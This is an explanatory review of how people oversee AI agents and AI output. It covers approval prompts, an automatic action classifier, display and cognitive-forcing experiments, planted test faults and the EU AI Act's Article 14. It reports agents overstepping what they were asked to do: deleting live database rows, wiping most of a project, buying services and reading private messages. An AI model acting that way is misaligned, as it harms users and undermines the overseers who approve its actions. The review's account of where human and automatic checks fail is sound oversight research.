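Serious harm sometimes gets past manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a language model to grade the harm. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% in flagged sessions where an automatic check approved actions.

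These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't establish which mode is safer overall. If the company had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, about six manual and seven automatic sessions would have been harmful. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

Public reports give more detail about what goes wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 are confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and checked its labels.

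User review was judged to have contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of these, approval was automatic, so no human judgment was involved. The 31 with unclear prompts are closer to a reviewing error, and a few reports involved both problems. One user had turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 36% doesn't measure how often review fails, because nobody reports the thousands of sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, or the dangerous commands that users refused. Among reports that made clear when users noticed the harm, 83% described users noticing it immediately. That figure probably overstates how easy harm is to notice, since people can't report damage they haven't discovered.

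### Patent examiners with fewer hours

None of these records can separate the effect of having less time from the effects of everything else that changed. A natural experiment, in which a rule or event changes some people's conditions for reasons unrelated to the items they are judging, can come closer. Frakes and Wasserman found one at the United States Patent Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent (*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, 2017). The examiners were reviewing human work, and no AI advised them.

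The US patent office expects examiners to work faster with each promotion, although the applications stay the same. Supervisors usually assign applications at random among examiners in the same field. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. The GS grades in the table are government pay grades. The last two columns show the increase, in percentage points, in the share of applications granted compared with grade GS-7.

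| Grade | Hours for an AI application | Hours for a compound tool | Rise in grants | Rise in grants, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

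As patent examiners' time per application fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, against an overall rate of 68%. They also searched less for earlier inventions and became less likely to reject applications as obvious. Such rejections take especially long because examiners have to piece together several earlier documents.

Besides changing how much time examiners have, promotion to the two highest steps lets them sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, which might also make them more lenient. But most of the increase in grants came at earlier steps, when a colleague still had to approve their decisions. Growing experience doesn't explain the increase either, since grants still rose with promotion after the researchers adjusted for years of service.

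Higher grant rates could mean that examiners had stopped rejecting good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions that applicants had also tried to patent in Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. After examiners were promoted, a smaller share of the inventions they approved also got patents there. This suggests that some of the extra grants were mistakes, though it does not give a catch rate.

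Patent examiners who are short of time have a particular reason to grant patents, because the law requires them to grant one unless they can state a ground for rejection. A rejection therefore takes research and writing, while a grant needs almost no justification. Code reviewers are in a similar position when they can approve a pull request with one click but must explain a refusal. However, the examiners had hours rather than seconds for each application, and they were not exposed to fluent AI explanations that could mislead them. The study is good evidence that less time can make professional reviewers more lenient, but the size of the effect may be quite different for AI output.

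### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Lack of time can also work against the applicant. In 2023 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica described how doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied claims that an algorithm had flagged. It selected those in which the patient's illness wasn't on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for the test or procedure, and they then went to a doctor to deny. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

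At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed them in batches without seeing patient records, and one described clicking through 50 denials in ten seconds. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

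This resembles automation bias, but the doctors' attention was only part of the problem, because without the patient's file they had no other cue to weigh against the algorithm's output. An executive who helped create the system said that reviewing each denial would be an administrative hassle and require many more doctors. Many of the claims were for a few hundred dollars, about what an ordinary review could cost, so skipping the review saved the insurer money, while patients had to pay for claims denied by mistake.

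Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It also said that no patient was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

In one case, a doctor in Maryland had a blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previous record of one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

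ProPublica also reported that a committee of the House of Representatives later asked Cigna for documents, joining state and federal regulators who were examining the practice. The committee's chair said that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80% of those appeals. So at least 16% of these refusals were overturned. The 80% can't be applied to the refusals that weren't appealed, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, or to the batch denials, which were a different kind of decision. Plan members also sued Cigna in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, they argued that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly, while Cigna said that it used the technology to verify coding.

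### Logs, natural experiments and case reports

Suppose the insurance reviewer's company raises her queue from 120 letters to 240. The company could soon see from its logs how many letters she approved and how long every letter was open on her screen, but not whether she missed more mistakes. If it had switched to a better language model in the same month, it also couldn't use the logs to separate the effect of the longer queue from that of the new model.

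A natural experiment could test whether longer queues raise approval rates. If a company assigned letters to offices at random, and illness at one office left its reviewers with longer queues, a higher approval rate there would probably be due to the queues. The company would still need a second opinion on the letters, as the European and Japanese decisions provided for patents, to find out whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

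A customer's complaint might reveal a problem that neither method was designed to find, such as a screen that lets reviewers approve letters without opening the claim file. A single complaint can prove that this is possible, but complaints don't show how often it happens. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a batch denial. If people appealed wrong denials no more often than correct ones, an insurer that relied on appeals would miss 19 of every 20 mistakes.

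## Tests of changes to review interfaces and workload

An employer whose reviewers are missing mistakes can change what the reviewers see, make them think before they accept an answer, or give them fewer items to judge. Researchers have tested several changes to review screens and a few ways of reducing the number of items. Most other ideas about workload, including breaks, rotation and caps on volume, are still proposals.

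### What a permission prompt displays

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four displays for approving an AI agent's actions. The study assigned 20 unpaid volunteers to each display, and each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start.

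The first display gave a short description of the action, like an ordinary permission prompt. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also quoted the user's restriction and listed everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The fourth had the same facts as the third, plus a sentence above the buttons stating what the action and the earlier steps would do together. That sentence linked to the steps it was based on, but the volunteer still had to judge whether the result broke the restriction.

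| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Between the first display and the last, the volunteers' refusal rate rose by 31 percentage points for unsafe requests and by 6 for legitimate ones. They had therefore become better at telling the two apart, as well as more willing to refuse.

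Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of reorganising the same facts is much less certain. After adjustment for the type of task and other differences, volunteers' approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth display than with the third, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. They decided about five seconds faster with the fourth display. When unsafe requests depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers did equally badly with both displays, approving 7 of 30 with each.

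Unsafe requests are much rarer at work than in this experiment. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers respond at the rates in the table. Reviewers shown the fourth display instead of the short description would stop about 1.5 more unsafe requests, but they would also refuse 58 more legitimate ones and spend almost five more hours reading. A company might accept that tradeoff for payments and deletions but not for every command.

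The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the combined effect. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that produces such statements, it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. A reviewer who had learned to trust the statements might approve the seven missed violations without reading the log.

### Keeping earlier information in view

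The laboratory experiments on memory suggest that the user's requirements and the agent's relevant earlier actions should stay on the reviewer's screen. People who had to recall cues tended to rely on fewer of them, and striking cues came to mind whether or not they were useful. A reviewer who has to remember an instruction may therefore give it less weight than a familiar file name in front of her. This is an inference, because the participants chose between invented murder suspects and did not review AI outputs.

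Hossain and colleagues quote the user's restriction word for word so that people don't have to reconstruct it from memory. Their experiment doesn't test this reasoning, because the first two displays left the restriction out and the third added it together with the log. Either addition could explain why volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests. A direct test would show the restriction to every reviewer at the start and keep it on the screen for only half of them.

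Displaying a long log in full could also make the one relevant step hard to find. The memory experiments support keeping useful information visible, but they don't establish how much of the log to include.

### Making people think before they accept

Reviewers may not read the relevant facts even when they have them all. Cognitive forcing is a way of making people think about a problem before they see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

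In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. In the two ordinary designs, they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these designs also included a note when the AI was unsure.

When the AI was wrong, 64% of choices by participants with an ordinary design matched the AI's wrong ingredient, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's errors. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

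Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. With forcing, participants did better when the AI was wrong, so they probably did slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals the AI got right, versus 72% with the ordinary designs. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough calculation from small differences. An employer may still prefer forcing if accepting one wrong answer does more harm than losing several right ones.

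Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait for each of 120 letters would take up one of the insurance reviewer's six hours, unless she read the claim file while she waited. Buçinca and colleagues set no deadline, but in the experiment with sick aliens, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted poor advice less often, even with timers on the screen.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but on average didn't like them significantly less. Participants who liked or trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its review screen by a satisfaction survey could easily choose a bad one.

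Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding thinking. On the stricter measure, these people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

A gentler method is to give only part of an explanation, so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) tested this in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, though the results varied with task difficulty and with how much people liked to think. Correcting text is fairly close to the insurance reviewer's work, but a misread policy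 is harder to spot than a spelling mistake.

Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grew tired of alerts. A reviewer who has to answer "What evidence supports this?" forty times a day may start to type the same answer each time. Experiments have seldom lasted long enough to show whether this happens. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested these methods within single sessions.

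### Rules that users write in advance

Letting people decide once for a whole category of actions should reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

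One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had decided in advance which actions could run and which needed approval. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Extra actions blocked | Extra actions approved when asked | Time per person |
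|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model chose what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the model's selection was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules also took time, so using them did not clearly save time overall.

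Of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and "allow" rules had let through only 15. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they usually approved the action when the prompt came.

Strict participants may have chosen "never" and so left the prompts to more lenient people. That can't explain the whole result, because the 39.6% already includes actions that "never" rules blocked. People who had just written rules may have felt that they had dealt with the risks and could relax, but Yan's experiment did not test this.

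The extra actions were not always harmful or unwanted. Even in the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. This doesn't explain why the rule-writers approved more, because all three groups saw the same descriptions of the actions. A more serious weakness is that Yan recruited some participants for the rules group alone after the main recruitment, so assignment was not fully random. All participants also knew that no real money or messages were involved.

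The second group provides a small test of whether people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. The model had removed eight harmless prompts, but participants blocked no more of the extra actions than people who saw all 18. Eighteen prompts are unlikely to tire anyone, though, so the result may not apply to someone who answers hundreds.

### An automatic check in place of prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most users of its coding agent to approve routine actions. A classifier, a model that labels each action acceptable or unacceptable, now checks them by default. It blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

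In the company's experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier's block rate did not change as sessions went on. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed, where a second check was most needed. By the published counts, using both checks would have raised the block rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. As noted earlier, the testers may have had little reason to care about the files.

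The comparison doesn't include a false alarm rate for the classifier. One corporate customer reported at least one block in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate necessary blocks from unnecessary ones. Hossain and colleagues measured how their own automatic check affected both safety and legitimate work. It reduced the number of test runs in which an agent did something unsafe from 52 to 6 of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. A second agent had almost the same results.

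In Anthropic's records of real use, serious unrequested harm was also less common with the classifier, occurring in 2.4% of flagged sessions, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. These data have the selection problems already described, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The comparison could also be skewed if the safety systems flag sessions for different reasons in the two modes. Suppose they flag 1,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 of each 1,000 (6.3%) contain serious harm. If they also flag 1,625 automatic sessions in which the classifier prevented something, the share with serious harm in that mode falls to 63 of 2,625, or 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions is the same. Anthropic does not say what leads to a flag, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

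An automatic check may also move work to a later stage. Anthropic reports that corporate users of the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive anyway, but if the classifier caused the increase, their colleagues have more pull requests to review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Rare faults and planted ones

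Removing safe items can make review easier, apart from any effect on tiredness, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005 by asking people to search for targets in images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

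*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes that could cause the effect: people stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before they call something a target. In signal detection terms, most of the change is in bias rather than sensitivity. For example, a reviewer who has read fifty sound letters may notice an odd sentence in the next one but assume there is a good reason for it.

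The effect may be weaker in review work than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and unfamiliar faces in which it appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people did the opposite and counted more borderline items as members of the rare category. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn whether they were right. They also usually compare a text with other documents rather than find an object in a picture.

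The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Paying people more for finding rare targets has helped too, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

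Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Each student searched 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T, both with and without an intervention. For half the students, the intervention was 50 extra images mixed in with the others. All 50 contained a T, and after each one the students saw where the T was. The other students had a single burst of 50 images, half with a T.

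With either intervention, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms remained below 2.2%. They also searched slightly longer before deciding that an image had no T (2.99 seconds compared with 2.76). Later experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets similar to the planted ones. If the insurance company planted only letters with wrong amounts, its reviewer might get better at finding wrong amounts but no better at finding misread policy clauses.

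Planting enough faults to change a reviewer's expectations would give her much more to check. Becker and colleagues raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a batch of 60 letters, three of them faulty, the company would have to add 16 faulty letters, which would take 96 minutes to check at six minutes each.

Planting faults to measure the catch rate takes much less time. Two faulty letters a day take 12 minutes and provide 100 tests in 50 working days. If the reviewer catches 70 of them, her true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 61% and 79%. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Whoever plants the letters must make sure that none reaches a customer.

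In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that reviewers who miss a planted test item could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who expect to be punished for missing planted items may learn to recognise them and concentrate on those.

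### Proposals for managing workload

Triage means giving more attention to items where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human approval to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. It also suggests relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable. Relaxing approval is sensible only if someone has checked the agents' work properly, because an agent whose reviewers approve everything also appears to have a perfect record.

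Experts seem to prefer checking selected AI outputs to checking all of them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. This is evidence of how participants experienced the work, and they may be wrong about which method catches more errors.

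Triage fails if it sends faulty items to the group that gets little attention. A company can protect itself by having someone fully check a random sample of that group. The sample catches few faults, but the company can use it to estimate how many the triage rule misses. The sample needs to be random because a reviewer who picks suspicious-looking items will miss the faults that look normal.

Breaks and rotation have less direct support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and dividing long jobs into shifts. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) draws on experience in software projects to recommend alternating work that relies heavily on AI with other work. Neither source tests its advice. The best reason to expect a benefit comes from *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026),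 a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets. If people miss rare targets because their minds wander, a rest might help, but the experiment compared levels of prevalence and did not test work schedules.

Breaks also have to improve accuracy enough to make up for the lost checking time. If the insurance reviewer rests for ten minutes of every hour, she can fully check 50 letters an hour instead of 60. She finds as many mistakes as before only if the breaks raise her catch rate by a fifth, such as from 75% to 90%. That is plausible if she would otherwise be exhausted by the afternoon, but not if she already catches 90% without breaks.

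Rotation has a different drawback, because the new reviewer has to learn what the previous one knew. This hardly matters when the letters are separate, but someone who takes over reviewing an agent's job halfway through needs to know the original instructions and the agent's earlier actions, which she hasn't seen.

A cap on volume would limit the insurance reviewer to the 60 letters a day that she can check properly. Newman and colleagues report that large and numerous AI-written pull requests strain developers' attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews. This is a reason to try a cap, but they did not test one. A cap on the size of each pull request might also help, but authors could split one large change into ten small ones that are harder to understand separately.

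A cap on review doesn't reduce the work unless the company also produces fewer items. If 120 letters arrive each day and the reviewer reviews only 60, 300 letters are waiting after five days. Garousi recommends fixed periods for reviewing AI output so that the work does not spread through the day, but a fixed period becomes another deadline if the number of arriving items isn't limited. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would also remove productivity targets that reward volume, which would at least stop penalising the reviewer for taking the time she needs.

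### Dividing six hours of review

Suppose 30 of the insurance reviewer's 120 letters are high-stakes, such as refusals of large claims, and the other 90 are routine. Each group contains three mistakes on average. A missed mistake causes 6,000 minutes of work in a high-stakes letter and 600 in a routine one. As before, a full check takes six minutes and finds 90% of mistakes. Comparing the amounts takes half a minute and flags 60% of faulty letters, along with 2% of sound ones. Assume a full check always reveals whether a difference in the amounts is a mistake.

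She could divide her 360 minutes like this:

| Use of time | Letters | Minutes | Mistakes found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of high-stakes letters | 30 | 180 | 2.7 of 3 |
| Comparison of amounts in routine letters | 90 | 45 | – |
| Full check of routine letters whose amounts differ | 3.5 | 21 | 1.8 of 3 |
| Full check of other routine letters, chosen at random | 10 | 60 | 0.1 |
| Planted letters | 2 | 12 | – |
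| Breaks and letters that take longer than expected | – | 42 | – |

On average she finds 4.6 of the six mistakes. If she spent all six hours fully checking the 30 high-stakes letters and 30 randomly chosen routine ones, she would find only 3.6 and have no time for a break.

The checks that save the most time per minute of checking come first. A full check of a high-stakes letter saves an average of 540 minutes (10% × 90% × 6,000), or 90 minutes for each minute spent. Comparing the amounts in routine letters and following up the differences saves 1,080 minutes for 66 minutes of work, or about 16 for each minute. The random full checks save barely more time than they take. They mainly test whether matching amounts are still a good sign that a letter is correct.

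If a new language model made fewer arithmetic mistakes but misread more policies, the comparison might pick out only 20% of the faulty routine letters. She would then find about 3.5 mistakes a day instead of 4.6. The random checks would reveal the change only slowly. Over 20 working days, she would find about five mistakes in them instead of two, and that difference could still be due to chance. The company should therefore check a larger sample whenever it changes the model.

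If the queue doubled and the proportions stayed the same, checking the 60 high-stakes letters would take all 360 minutes. By the same calculation, she should check those letters and release the routine ones unread, which would let through six routine mistakes a day. To avoid this, the company would have to hire another reviewer, send fewer letters, or find an automatic way to compare the amounts.

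### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that systems it classes as high-risk be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

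Article 14 does not set a catch rate or a minimum time per item. An overseer with 30 seconds per letter could have the authority to reject any of them and still be unable to tell which ones to reject. Planting faulty letters and measuring how many she catches would give the company some evidence that its oversight is effective, which a record of her approvals would not.

Overseeing agents may be even harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that emergency stops and reversals may not work when agents act faster than people can follow or take irreversible actions. It adds that effective oversight can be expensive and remove much of the benefit of letting an agent work alone.

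The National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.
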